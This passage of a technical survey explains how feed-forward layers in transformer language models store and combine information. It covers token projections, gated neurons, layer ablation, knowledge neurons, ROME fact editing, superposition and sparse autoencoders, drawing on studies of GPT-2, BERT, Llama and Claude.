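In 2022, Geva and colleagues asked the looser question of whether the top tokens in a value's list have anything in common. They randomly drew ten values per layer from the same 16-layer model and from GPT-2, 280 in total. Graduate students in language processing examined the top 30 tokens for each value and recorded any pattern that at least four of them shared, taking 8.5 minutes per value on average. They also examined random vectors with the same mean and spread as the real values, and the summed outputs of whole layers.

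| Projected vector | Tokens fitting a concept, 16-layer model | Tokens fitting a concept, GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Single value | 55.1% | 36.7% |
| Random vector | 22.7% | 16% |
| Output of a whole layer | 19.7% | 11.8% |

The figures for values and layer outputs leave out groups of function words and punctuation. One value in GPT-2 raises "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda", "burgers", "bar" and "sushi", and another raises "which", "whose" and "whom". In the 16-layer model, the annotators found no semantic or grammatical patterns for the random vectors, only groups of names. Single values are clearly easier to interpret than random vectors, though in GPT-2 nearly two-thirds of the top tokens fitted no pattern. Geva and colleagues think the true share of tokens that fit a pattern is higher, because the annotators saw tokens and word fragments without context.

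Values were readable at every depth, including the layers where the agreement test had found almost no agreement. This makes it unlikely that early layers use an entirely different space and favours the second explanation for their low agreement. A value that raises the scores of related words, such as "coffee", "burgers" and "sushi", can still shape the prediction, but it does not represent the distribution of tokens that follows some pattern in the text. The 2022 result therefore supports a weaker claim than the original conjecture.

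To test whether the projections predict a neuron's effect, the researchers changed activations while GPT-2 was generating text. They spent less than five minutes choosing ten values that promote words such as "safe" and "thank", then held the activations of those neurons at 3. On 1,225 prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, the share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5% to 30.8%. Ten values selected by an automatic toxicity filter reduced it only to 52.7%, so the choice of values matters. The intervention also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text, raising its perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token) from 21.7 to 25.3. The experiment shows that a value has roughly the effect its list suggests when researchers force the neuron on, but not what the neuron does at its normal activations.

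In gated models from 2024, a single value can hold several groups of words. Avrahamy and colleagues split the values of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B into separate directions, as they did with the input weights. To test a direction, they inserted the value into a prompt that leads the model to repeat its input, and counted the direction's tokens in the output. Removing the direction from the value made these tokens 87–90% rarer, while removing a different direction from the same value made them 14–24% more common. However, an active neuron writes all its directions at once, so the rest of the network has to separate the relevant one from the others.

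### Pushing tokens up and down

A token can reach the top of the prediction because neurons raise its score or because they lower the scores of other tokens. Geva and colleagues compared these two effects in 2022 using the ten largest writes in a layer, measured by the activation times the length of the value. They examined cases where a layer moved the model's eventual choice to the top and it stayed there, and cases where the leading token lost its place. In a 24-layer GPT-2, the tokens that rose received an average score of 1.3 from these writes, with a maximum of 8.5. The tokens that fell received an average of 0.1, with a maximum of 4.0 and a minimum of −3.6. They concluded that feed-forward layers work mainly by promoting tokens, and that a leading token loses its place because others overtake it.

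The conclusion depends on where zero is set. Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so lowering one token's score by 2 has the same effect as raising every other token's score by 2. A token with a score near zero may still have received less than the average token. There is good evidence that a few strong writes raise the winning token's score, but weaker evidence that no writes lower the losing token's score. Scores in the last few layers were also strongly negative for the leading token. Geva and colleagues traced this to about 1–2% of the values, which raise either very common or very unlikely tokens and are mostly active when the next token is easy to predict.

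A year later, Voita and colleagues looked at the bottom of the lists as well as the top. They projected the values of OPT's token detectors, which are neurons that activate on one word and its variants. Over 80% of these values point away from the tokens that activate the neuron. In the 66-billion-parameter model, a detector for "weather" raises "patterns" and "conditions" and lowers "weather". One for "school" raises "girl", "boy" and "district", and forms of "school" are at the very bottom of its list.

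This behaviour makes sense because the stream starts out representing the current token and has to end up representing the next one, which is usually different. Voita and colleagues argue that the model actively removes the current token, which doesn't just fade as later writes are added. Their finding fits the 2022 study better than it may seem to, because the same write that removes "weather" also promotes a likely next token, "patterns". But the finding concerns only token detectors, a small minority of the neurons in a 2022 model with ReLU.

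### Adding and subtracting in gated layers

When a gated neuron's gate score is positive (an open gate) and its key score is negative, the neuron subtracts its value, which reverses its list of tokens. Gerstner and Schütze describe a neuron in OLMo-7B that raises the score of "when" if its activation is negative and lowers it if the activation is positive. Flipping the signs of both the key and the value also leaves the neuron's output unchanged. The tokens that a gated neuron "promotes" therefore depend on the sign of its activation.

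The relation between what a neuron reads and what it writes does not have this problem. Gerstner and Schütze measure it by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. They count two vectors as aligned if the cosine is above 0.5 and as opposed if it is below −0.5. For the gate vector, only the absolute value of the cosine matters.

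| Class | Value against key | Value against gate vector | Typical effect with an open gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | Aligned | Aligned or opposed | Strengthens the direction it detects |
| Conditional enrichment | Aligned | Unrelated | Strengthens the key's direction if the gate's condition holds |
| Depletion | Opposed | Aligned or opposed | Weakens the direction it detects |
| Conditional depletion | Opposed | Unrelated | Weakens the key's direction if the gate's condition holds |
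| Proportional change | Unrelated | Aligned or opposed | Changes the gate's direction by an amount that depends on the key |
| Orthogonal output | Unrelated | Unrelated | Writes a direction it does not read |

In all 12 models studied, including several from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, the typical neuron in the early-middle layers writes in roughly the direction of its key, and the typical neuron in the last layers writes against it. In Llama-3.2-3B, 25% of all neurons write along a direction they read, and up to half do so in the early-middle layers. More than 80% of these are conditional enrichment neurons.

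Older models without gates have the opposite order. In GPT-2, neurons that write against their own input are mostly in the earlier layers. In OPT, Voita and colleagues found in 2023 that early token detectors suppress the tokens they detect. This finding may not carry over to current models, whose early-middle layers mostly have weights that would strengthen what they read.

Weights alone don't determine what these neurons do on a given token, because SiLU and GELU are slightly negative when a gate is closed. For example, a SiLU neuron with a gate score of −1 and a key score of 2 has an activation of about −0.54. If its value points along its key, the neuron then weakens the direction it would strengthen with an open gate. *Closed Gates Leak* (Dam and Gopalakrishnan, 2026) measured the combined effect in ten gated models. At a given token, 62–83% of the gates were closed, and 53–91% of the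 neurons in the middle layers had values that pointed at least slightly along their keys. Together with the other neurons' writes, these small subtractions reduced an average direction in the stream by 15–46% per layer. An "enrichment" layer can thus weaken most of the directions it reads, while the few neurons with open gates strengthen particular ones.

### From many writes to one output

Most neurons' lists are of little use for predicting what the whole layer will favour. Geva and colleagues ran the model on 4,000 prefixes it had not seen in training and projected each layer's summed output. In every layer, the sum's top token matched no individual value's top token in at least about 68% of cases. The comparison included all 4,096 values, whether or not their neurons were active, so each layer had many chances for a match.

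This can happen because a token that ranks second for many neurons can get a higher total score than tokens that each rank first for only one. In the toy layer, the first neuron adds (2, 0), which gives "coffee", "juice" and "tea" scores of 2, 0 and 1.6. The second adds (0, 2), which gives them 0, 2 and 1.6. The sum, (2, 2), gives "tea" the highest score, 3.2, while "coffee" and "juice" each score 2.

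When a value shared the layer's top token, that token was a common function word such as "the" or "of" in 60% of cases, and the prefix had fewer than five tokens in 43%. Geva and colleagues suggest that single neurons may store very frequent continuations directly. For other text, a layer's contribution comes from the combination of values. The 2022 annotations are consistent with this, since the outputs of whole layers were even less readable than random vectors when function words were excluded. This complicates the key-value reading, because the units are easiest to interpret one at a time, but the prediction comes from sums that their lists do not describe.

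### Refinement from layer to layer

Each layer's output is itself only one addition to the stream. In the 16-layer model, the stream's top-scoring token already matched the model's final prediction for roughly a third of the prefixes in the bottom few layers. The share grew rapidly from layer 10 onwards. In most cases, the feed-forward layer's output scored a different token highest, but adding that output left the stream's top token unchanged. When the top token did change, the new one was usually a third token and rarely the one the layer's output had scored highest.

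Geva and colleagues conjectured that a feed-forward layer can act as a veto, lowering the leading token's score so that another strong candidate replaces it. They examined 100 cases in which the last layer changed the prediction to a token that was neither the leading one nor the one the layer itself scored highest. In 34 cases the new token was related to the old one, such as "gastric" changing to "stomach". In the other 66 it was semantically distant, such as "people" changing to "same". The final layer can therefore still change the prediction substantially, so "refinement" somewhat understates its effect.

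In 2022, Geva and colleagues used the early agreement to stop the computation before the final layer. They decided when to stop by comparing the largest writes in a layer with those from earlier cases in which the prediction had settled. They skipped 20% of the layers on average, and the early prediction matched the full model's 94.1% of the time.

Gated models show a pattern that looks like a veto on a larger scale. In 2025 Patrawala and colleagues found that neighbouring layers write partly against each other, with an average cosine of about −0.2 in five of seven model families. They proposed that one layer adds candidate features and the next removes the inappropriate ones. Dam and Gopalakrishnan tested this by removing the previous layer's write from the input of the next feed-forward layer. They found that the next layer did write against the previous layer's write, but it wrote at least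 as strongly against the previous layer's output from a different token, which there was no reason to remove.

They attribute the cancellation to closed gates, which reduce nearly everything the layer reads. To test this, they trained Qwen2.5-0.5B further while gradually reducing the negative side of its activation function to zero. The cosine between neighbouring layers rose from −0.184 to +0.021, compared with −0.170 in a copy trained the same way without the change. The altered model also predicted text less well, with a loss 0.165 higher. Writing against the stream is therefore not necessarily a response to an error in the prediction. The experiment does not rule out vetoes of particular tokens, since it tested general directions, not individual features.

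### The last feed-forward layer of GPT-2

Balogh gives the most detailed account of how one layer's writes combine, having examined all 3,072 neurons in the last feed-forward layer of GPT-2 Small on Wikipedia text. Balogh names 27 of them. Seven "consensus" neurons are each active on most tokens and track some feature of ordinary prose, such as a clause that continues or a reference to a date or a price. The other 20 form what Balogh calls an exception handler. One is strongly active on 11.3% of tokens, mainly where the text is hard to predict, and the other 19 are active with it to varying degrees.

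| Group | Neurons | Main effect | Share of the output's size on these tokens | Change in perplexity when removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core | 5 | Raises function words such as "the" and "in" | 54% | +0.2% |
| Differentiators | 10 | Lowers wrong candidates, repairs word fragments | 23% | +1.3% |
| Specialists | 5 | Responds to paragraph and clause boundaries | 4% | −0.3% |
| All three | 20 | | | +2.1% |

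The five core neurons make the largest writes, which favor "the", but they have little effect on perplexity. The ten neurons that lower wrong candidates have about six times as much effect. Suppression therefore matters more here than the 2022 account of promotion would suggest, at least in the last layer, where that study also found strongly negative scores. Setting the neuron that marks exceptions to zero changes perplexity by less than 0.1%, so it doesn't act as a switch. The other 3,045 neurons, about 99% of the layer, remain unexplained.

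Balogh also measured how the whole layer changes the probability of the actual next token. When none of the seven consensus neurons is active, the layer raises that probability by 0.187 on average. The effect shrinks as more of them become active and turns negative at five. With all seven active, the layer lowers the probability by 0.020. Five or more are active on 89% of tokens, so by this measure the layer makes predictions worse most of the time. Balogh suggests skipping the layer when all seven are active, which would save computation and improve predictions.

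An earlier paper by Balogh, *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (2026), gives reason to doubt this. Removing the layer's output raised perplexity by 43.3% on tokens with no consensus, and by 10.1% even on tokens with full consensus. The results are compatible because perplexity depends on the logarithm of the probability. Raising a token's probability from 0.001 to 0.01 increases its log probability by 2.3, while lowering another's from 0.9 to 0.8 reduces its log probability by only 0.12. A layer can therefore reduce the average probability slightly and still prevent the worst errors. The two papers place very different shares of tokens in the no-consensus group, 2.3% and 0.1%, so their levels are not closely comparable.

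Balogh found no similar circuit in the other 11 layers and predicts that deeper models will have one in their last layer. The evidence so far comes from one small, ungated model from 2019, tested on one type of text.

### Removing and resizing whole layers

In newer models too, the last feed-forward layer can matter a great deal for a few tokens. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) examined OLMoE, a 16-layer model in which each feed-forward layer consists of 64 smaller ones, called experts, and each token uses eight of them. Removing the seven experts with the most weight raised the average loss by 0.431 in the last layer, but by no more than 0.083 in the five other layers tested. The median increase was below 0.02 even in the last layer, but the loss there rose by 2.6 or more for the worst-affected 5% of tokens.

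How much a layer matters can also depend on the type of input. *More Bits Won't Fix It* (2026) tested Gemma-4, which processes both images and text, by setting the feed-forward outputs of three neighbouring layers to zero. The intact model's loss on 80 answers was 0.653.

| Layers | Tokens affected | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 4–6 | Image | +0.621 |
| 10–12 | Image | +0.082 |
| 13–15 | Image | +0.011 |
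| 19–21 | Image | +0.044 |
| 19–21 | Text | +0.678 |
| 28–30 | Image | −0.045 |
| 40–42 | Image | +0.377 |

For image tokens, the early and late layers are essential and the middle ones are nearly useless. Removing layers 19–21 does about 15 times as much damage for text tokens as for image tokens. These results come from a single task, so the middle layers might matter more for other image tasks.

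Ikeda, Yano and colleagues (2025), in *Layerwise Importance Analysis of Feed-Forward Networks in Transformer-based Language Models*, studied where a model needs feed-forward layers. They trained Llama-style models from scratch, leaving the feed-forward layer out of some blocks and widening it in the others to keep the total number of parameters the same. The widened layers were at the start, in the middle or at the end of the model. Removing a layer from a finished model instead measures how much the model has come to rely on it.

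Keeping feed-forward layers only in the middle 70% of blocks beat the standard design at every size. The average improvement over a set of language tasks was 3.8% for a 12-layer model with 285 million parameters, and 1.8% and 3.4% for models with 570 million parameters and 24 or 40 layers. For a 40-layer model with 1.2 billion parameters it was 1.3%, compared with 0.7% when the layers were at the start and 0.5% when they were at the end. The 12-layer model did better still with feed-forward layers in the last 90% of blocks, and the smaller 40-layer model did marginally better with them in the first 90%. Putting all the feed-forward parameters into 10–30% of the blocks usually made the model worse, even though the remaining layers were much wider, so a few very large collections of keys and values evidently work less well than a longer series of smaller ones.

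Ikeda and colleagues also used these runs to estimate the importance of each layer, and the first and last layers were below average at every model depth. The estimate is coarse because it divides a model's loss in performance equally among its missing layers. The low importance of the last layer appears to conflict with the results for OLMoE and GPT-2, where the last feed-forward layer clearly matters. But a model trained without feed-forward layers in its last blocks can learn to make the same corrections earlier, whereas a model that loses the layer after training cannot. The last layer may therefore matter in OLMoE and GPT-2 because training happened to place these corrections there, not because only a last layer can make them.

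## Whether single neurons store facts and concepts

A value that raises "drinks", "coffee" and "tea" has a recognisable topic, but a fact is more specific because it ties a subject to an answer. For example, a model that stores the capital of Ireland must produce "Dublin" and not just any city. Researchers have looked for such facts in single neurons and in whole layers, usually by changing something inside the model and checking whether the answer changes.

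### Knowledge neurons in BERT

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, asked which neurons BERT uses to fill the blank in sentences such as "The capital of Ireland is ...". They studied the 12-layer base model from 2018, which has 3,072 neurons in each layer, and recorded activations at the position of the blank. To score a neuron, they raise its activation from zero to its actual value a, keep everything else fixed, and add up the effect on P, the probability of the correct answer:

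score = a × ∫₀¹ P′(αa) dα

Here P′ is the rate at which the probability changes with the activation, and α runs from 0 to 1 (in practice in 20 steps). The integral equals P(a) − P(0), so the score is how much the probability would fall if this neuron alone were zero. If BERT gives "Dublin" a probability of 0.60, and would give it 0.45 without the neuron, the neuron scores 0.15.

Some neurons score highly because they handle grammar or wording. To remove them, Dai and colleagues express each fact in about nine ways on average and keep only neurons that reach a fifth of the top score in a set share of the versions. This share starts at 70%, and they adjust it for each relation (such as "capital of") until the average number of neurons per fact is between two and five. Because this procedure would produce a similar average for almost anything, the 4.13 neurons per fact they report is not evidence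 that BERT stores a fact in about four neurons.

The test set had 27,738 facts covering 34 relations. Setting a fact's knowledge neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Zeroing or doubling neurons chosen only for their high activation lowered the probability by about 1%. The drop from zeroing knowledge neurons mostly confirms that the selection worked, since the method picks neurons whose removal lowers the probability. Doubling is a somewhat more independent test, because it pushes the activations beyond the range used for scoring.

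Dai and colleagues also measured these neurons' activation on web text. It averaged 0.485 on text that mentions both the subject and the answer, with the answer hidden, and 0.019 on text that mentions only the subject, with a random word hidden. But the two sets also differ in the kind of word hidden. For capitals, the hidden word is always a city in the first set and can be anything in the second, so a neuron that activates whenever a city name is missing would give the same result.

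The overlap between facts suggests that many knowledge neurons work at this more general level. Two facts with the same relation share 1.23 neurons on average, and two with different relations share 0.09, which Dai and colleagues describe as almost none. However, each fact has only 4.13 knowledge neurons on average, so an overlap of 0.09 means that a typical knowledge neuron also belongs to about 2% of the facts with other relations, or more than 500 facts in this test set. It also belongs to about 30% of the facts with its own relation. A single neuron of this kind can't identify a fact, although a combination of four might.

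Their editing experiments support the same conclusion. When they set the values of the 20 neurons most common among facts about places of birth to zero, BERT's perplexity rose by 107% on that relation and 1% on other relations. For places of work, the increases were 141% and 10%. Changing a single fact was harder. They subtracted the old answer's word vector from the values of the fact's neurons and added eight times the new answer's, which made the new answer BERT's top prediction in 34.4% of cases. The same change to random neurons never worked, but that is a weak comparison because a neuron that is nearly inactive on a prompt has little effect there whatever its value is.

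### Locating and editing facts in the middle layers

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for facts in GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer decoder from 2019 with 1.5 billion parameters. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". The first run is normal and predicts "Seattle". The second adds random noise to the vectors of the subject, "The Space Needle", so that the model can no longer identify the building. The third repeats the second but restores one internal vector to its value from the first. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, the restored vector carries information that leads to the answer.

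Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token recovered up to 8.7 points, peaking at layer 15. Restoring feed-forward outputs there recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only up to 1.6. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt, in higher layers.

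To test the role of the feed-forward layers further, Meng and colleagues restored vectors as before but froze the feed-forward outputs at that token in their noisy state. Restoring the stream in the lowest layers now had little effect, while restoring it in higher layers worked about as well as before. Freezing the attention outputs instead did not have a comparable effect. They concluded that middle feed-forward layers recall properties of the subject when the model reads the end of the subject's name, and that attention later copies the relevant information to the end of the prompt.

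They then tried to write new facts into a single layer with a method called ROME, for rank-one model editing. ROME treats the layer as a key-value memory, but its key is not one neuron's weight vector. It is the list of all the layer's activations at the end of the subject's name, averaged over texts with different beginnings. The value is the layer's whole output at that point. If a is this list of activations, V the matrix of the neurons' values and t the desired output, ROME replaces V with

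V′ = V + (C⁻¹aᵀ)(t − aV) / (aC⁻¹aᵀ)

where C records how the activations vary together across a sample of Wikipedia text. Multiplying a by V′ gives exactly t, and C makes the change as harmless as possible for other inputs.

The toy layer from earlier shows what this does to the neurons. For the input (1, 2), its activations are 1, 2, 0 and 0, its first two values are (2, 0) and (0, 1), and its output is (2, 2). Suppose the output should be (7, 2) instead, and let C be the identity matrix. The output must then change by (5, 0). ROME changes each value in proportion to its neuron's activation, adding (1, 0) to the first and (2, 0) to the second. The values become (3, 0) and (2, 1), and the new output is 1 × (3, 0) + 2 × (2, 1) = (7, 2). The new fact is spread across both neurons. The edit also changes the output for any other input that activates the second neuron, which is why C matters in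 a real layer.

Meng and colleagues built a set of 21,919 false statements to test edits, such as that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine. After each edit, they checked whether the model preferred the false answer to the true one, on both the original prompt and paraphrases. They also checked whether it still preferred the true answer for similar subjects. The table shows how often each was true for GPT-2 XL.

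| Method | False answer preferred, original prompt | False answer preferred, paraphrases | True answer kept, similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 100% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| ROME | 100% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Editing knowledge neurons barely changed the model's preferences. Dai and colleagues developed that method for BERT, so it may suit a decoder less well, but the gap between it and ROME is very large. ROME's success supports the idea that feed-forward layers can hold facts, though the evidence is about patterns over a whole layer. Meng and colleagues note that their view differs from the one that treats each neuron as a separate memory.

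ROME finds the desired output t by searching for a vector that makes the rest of the model give the new answer. A successful edit therefore shows that later layers will use a vector inserted at that layer. This is evidence about what the layer can hold, but it doesn't show what the layer held before, and the old fact could still be somewhere else.

### Whether location predicts editing success

If an edit works by replacing a stored fact, it should work best in the layer where that fact is stored. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* They used causal tracing to estimate where GPT-J, a 28-layer decoder with 6 billion parameters, stores 652 facts that it completes correctly, and then edited each fact at several layers. Many facts appeared to be stored outside the layers that editing methods usually change (4–9), for example in layers 1–3 or 16–20.

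Tracing barely helped predict which edits would succeed. At layer 6, the default for ROME, edits worked slightly less well for facts with a stronger trace there (a correlation of −0.13), and in most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer to edit explained 94.7% of the variation in success on its own, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

ROME works so well that there was little variation for tracing to explain. It achieved 99% of the maximum possible improvement at layer 6 and over 96% at every other tested layer except the last. The other experiments are more informative because they covered four editing methods and five problems, including erasing a fact and strengthening one the model already recalled. The choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation in editing success on average. Much of the variation remained, but tracing never explained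 more than a further 3.2%. It did best on a problem that Hase and colleagues had designed to resemble tracing, in which the edited model had to give the right answer despite noise added to the subject.

Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that some happen to do so. An edit in one layer can then override what other layers contribute, because they all add to the same residual stream. Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any of the middle layers could hold any fact, so the two groups disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. But Meng and colleagues took the success of edits in the middle layers as confirmation of where facts are stored, while Hase and colleagues argue that where a fact is stored and where to edit it are different questions. In their view, tracing can correctly identify where the model carries information during a computation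 without showing where to edit.

Tracing can also place a fact only within a region of the model far larger than a neuron. As Hase and colleagues explain, researchers in practice restore several neighbouring layers at once, ten in one example and five in most of these experiments.

### Grammar, synonyms and reversed statements

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, made a broader objection. They applied the scoring method for knowledge neurons to grammar, using pairs of sentences such as "Carl cures those horses" and the ungrammatical "Carl cures that horses". In BERT, the method identified the same tenth-layer neuron for every noun combined with "these" or "those". It identified an eleventh-layer neuron for 93% of the combinations with "this" and 75% of those with "that". The method found about as few neurons for grammar as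 for facts, and in the same upper layers.

Setting the plural neuron to zero lowered the probability of plural words in general, including "two", "both" and "several", which were not used to find the neuron. It also lowered the probability of "scattered", which is grammatical with a singular noun ("scattered rioting") but more common with plurals. Niu and colleagues take this as a sign that the neuron tracks which words tend to occur together rather than a rule of grammar. The effect was usually too small to change BERT's choice, which was grammatical in 100% of cases before the edit and 94.8% after it. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite earlier tests in which edits to knowledge neurons succeeded between 1.7% and 47.9% of the time, depending on the model and dataset.

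ROME does much better on the edited statement, but the change often doesn't carry over to synonyms or reversed statements. After an edit that replaced "dentist" with "lawyer", GPT-2 XL recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still recommended a dentist for tooth pain. After an edit that made Rome the capital of Canada, the model still completed "Rome is the capital of" with Italy. On larger sets of synonyms and reversed statements, ROME succeeded much less often than on the original wording, both in GPT-2 XL and in Llama-2-7B, a gated model from 2023. Niu and colleagues conclude that feed-forward layers store "token expression patterns", which can often be described in linguistic terms but do not amount to knowledge.

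These findings support some parts of that conclusion better than others. The same method finds neurons for grammar, which shows that facts have no special kind of neuron, but a memory can hold both facts and grammar. The reversed statements are a demanding test, since Rome is the capital of Italy and the edit did nothing to remove that fact. Meng and colleagues had also reported that ROME changes a statement in one direction only, so "The Space Needle is in Seattle" and "The landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits.

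The dentist example may be better evidence about the edit than about the original memory. Before the edit, GPT-2 XL recommended a dentist for a toothache, for tooth pain and for "odontalgia", the medical term. The original association therefore covered all three wordings, and it survived for the two not used in the edit. This fits Hase and colleagues' explanation that an edit overrides the old fact for one input without replacing it.

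Niu and colleagues agree with Hase and colleagues about tracing but reject their suggestion that understanding a model better may not help to change it. They think methods such as ROME fail because these methods change only the feed-forward weights and ignore attention. Later work has also taken attention into account. *The AI Hippocampus* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of memory in language models, describes facts, grammar and common sense as cases of "knowledge circuits", sets of connected attention and feed-forward components that other researchers identified by cutting the connections between them. The survey also describes a 2023 study that blocked one type of layer at a time and found that early feed-forward layers added most of the information about the subject, while higher attention layers picked out the requested attribute. This is close to the division of labour that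 Meng and colleagues proposed.

*Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025) extends the search for knowledge neurons to a model that handles images as well as text, and selects neurons partly by how much their activations differ between inputs. Suppressing these neurons impaired the target knowledge more than suppressing neurons selected by an earlier method, but also did more damage to other knowledge. A neuron can therefore matter more for one fact than for others, which is a weaker property than storing the fact.

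### Knowledge neurons in the last layer of GPT-2

In the 2026 study of GPT-2 Small, Balogh applied the scoring method to the last feed-forward layer, which contains the 27 neurons with named roles. For each of 20 factual prompts, Balogh took the 20 neurons with the highest scores. On average, 7.3 of them were among the 27, about 40 times as many as expected by chance, and eight neurons were in the top 20 for at least 16 of the 20 prompts. If the highest-scoring neurons stored items such as "Paris" or "Jupiter", they should differ from prompt to prompt.

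Setting the top 20 neurons to zero raised the probability of the correct answer by 8 percentage points on average. The probability rose for 17 prompts and fell for one. Balogh concludes that these neurons direct the computation and do not store facts. They make function words such as "the" more likely, so removing them raises the probability of the factual answer, which other parts of the model have already supplied.

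It is odd that removing 20 high-scoring neurons together raised the probability of the answer, because a high score, as Dai and colleagues define it, means that removing the neuron alone lowers that probability. This could happen only if the neurons interact strongly or the ranking includes neurons with large negative effects. Balogh also doesn't describe comparing paraphrases, which Dai and colleagues do to filter out neurons with general roles. The experiment therefore shows that a high score alone doesn't identify a store of facts, but it is not a full test of the original method.

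A second experiment does not depend on the scores. For each of 160 factual prompts, Balogh added up the writes of the layer's unnamed neurons, largest first, and checked whether the correct answer ever appeared among the ten tokens the sum raised most. It did for 18 prompts, mostly ones with few plausible continuations, such as "second" after "300,000 km per". None of the 15 capitals appeared. "Paris" ranked no higher than 6,092nd in the layer's writes, although it ranked fifth in the full model's prediction.

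The last layer of GPT-2 Small thus seems to add few facts. But Meng and colleagues place recall in the middle layers, at the subject's name rather than at the end of the prompt, so on their account the last layer is where one would least expect to find facts. Balogh accepts that middle layers may promote correct answers, and leaves open whether the neurons in BERT store facts. These experiments do not establish the further claim that ROME changes only how a model directs its computation, because ROME edits middle layers.

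### Superposition

Facts are unlikely to have neurons of their own, because there are too few neurons. BERT-base has 36,864. If each fact had four neurons to itself, the model could store about 9,000 facts, which is a third of the number in the test set and a tiny fraction of what a text about the world contains. A model can store far more facts by reusing neurons in different combinations.

Take a layer with four neurons, and let each feature (a fact, a topic or any other property of the input) activate exactly two of them. There are six ways to choose two neurons out of four, so the layer can represent six features:

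| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| E | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A later layer can detect feature A by adding the activations of neurons 1 and 2, subtracting 1 and applying ReLU. The result is 1 if A is present and 0 if any other single feature is. But because six features share four neurons, an arrangement called superposition, someone who looks only at the inputs that activate neuron 1 will find three unrelated kinds of text, for A, B and C.

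Superposition can make different combinations of features indistinguishable. If A and F are present together, all four neurons are active, and the detectors for all six features give 1. The same happens if B and E are present together. Such confusion is rare if only a few features are present at a time and the layer is wide. A layer with 4,096 neurons has over 8 million pairs, and two random pairs have a neuron in common only about 0.1% of the time. Superposition therefore works best for features that are rarely present, as most facts are.

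Viewing feed-forward layers as key-value memories suggests a related explanation. Jia and colleagues describe a 2025 hypothesis about why these layers use ReLU instead of the exponential function in softmax. ReLU separates good matches from moderate ones less sharply than the exponential does, which would make a layer more likely to store several unrelated facts under similar keys.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

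If features are combinations of neurons, one needs a way to recover the combinations. The most common tool is a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that takes a vector x from inside a model and rebuilds it from a small number of learned directions. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, write the rebuilt vector as

x̂ = b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + fₙ(x)dₙ

where dᵢ is the direction of feature i and fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ·x + cᵢ) is its activation. Training adjusts all the vectors and constants to minimise

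‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁(x)‖d₁‖ + … + fₙ(x)‖dₙ‖)

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt vector, and the second penalises using many features at once. In the four-neuron example, an autoencoder with six features could learn the six pairs. Its detector for A would have weights (1, 1, 0, 0) and the constant −1.

Apart from its constants, this autoencoder has the same form as a classic feed-forward layer, with a key eᵢ and a value dᵢ for each feature. It has a different purpose, however, and usually has many more units, far fewer of which are active. A transcoder is closer still to the original layer. It takes the layer's input and learns to predict its output, also with few active features, so it can serve as a more readable substitute.

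Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained three autoencoders, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features, on the residual stream in the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model released in March 2024. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and they accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the stream. One feature is active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Chinese, Russian and several other languages, and on pictures of the bridge, although the researchers trained the autoencoder only on text. Another is active on many kinds of error in code, such as misspelled variables and division by zero, but not on spelling mistakes in ordinary English.

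They then compared a sample of features from the smallest autoencoder with the neurons in all earlier layers. For 82% of the features, the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less, and the best-matching neurons rarely had a similar meaning to the features. In a sample of 50 neurons and 50 features, the neurons seemed much harder to interpret than the features and were typically active in several unrelated contexts. Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, also described 100 random features and 100 random neurons and predicted their activations on new text. Its predictions were significantly better for the features.

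We would expect these results if the model stores concepts in superposition and an autoencoder separates them. But the comparison can't show that the model uses the features. An autoencoder is trained to have few active units, which may make its features easier to describe even if they don't match the model's own units. Interventions provide some evidence that the model does use the features. When Templeton and colleagues held the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its maximum activation, Claude described itself as the bridge. Suppressing the code-error feature made Claude predict the output of faulty code as if the code were correct.

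### Neurons against autoencoder features

A year later Ye and colleagues found a much smaller gap. They ran the same tests on neurons, autoencoders and transcoders, and used a transformer with random weights as a control. The table shows results from two of the tests for a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, both gated models from 2024. In sparse probing, a simple classifier uses activations to predict a property of a text, such as its sentiment. The description test works like OpenAI's for GPT-2, except that the language model predicts only whether a unit will be active, not how strongly.

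| Units | Probing, Gemma | Probing, Llama | Description, Gemma | Description, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder features | 0.846 | 0.879 | 0.782 | 0.817 |
| Transcoder features | 0.854 | – | 0.790 | – |
| All neurons | 0.827 | 0.876 | 0.710 | 0.751 |
| Ten most active neurons per token | 0.768 | 0.832 | 0.772 | 0.807 |
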